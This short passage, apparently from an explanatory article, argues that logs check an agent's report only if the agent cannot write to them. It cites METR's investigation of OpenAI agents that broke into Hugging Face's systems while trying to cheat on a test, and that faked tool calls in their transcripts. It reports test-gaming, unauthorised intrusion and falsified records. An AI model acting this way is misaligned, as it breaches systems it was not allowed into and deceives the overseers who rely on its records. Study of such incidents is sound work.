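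Agents have also tampered with the record, and a log is an independent check on an agent's report only if the agent cannot write to it. Smyth and colleagues cite the evaluator METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.
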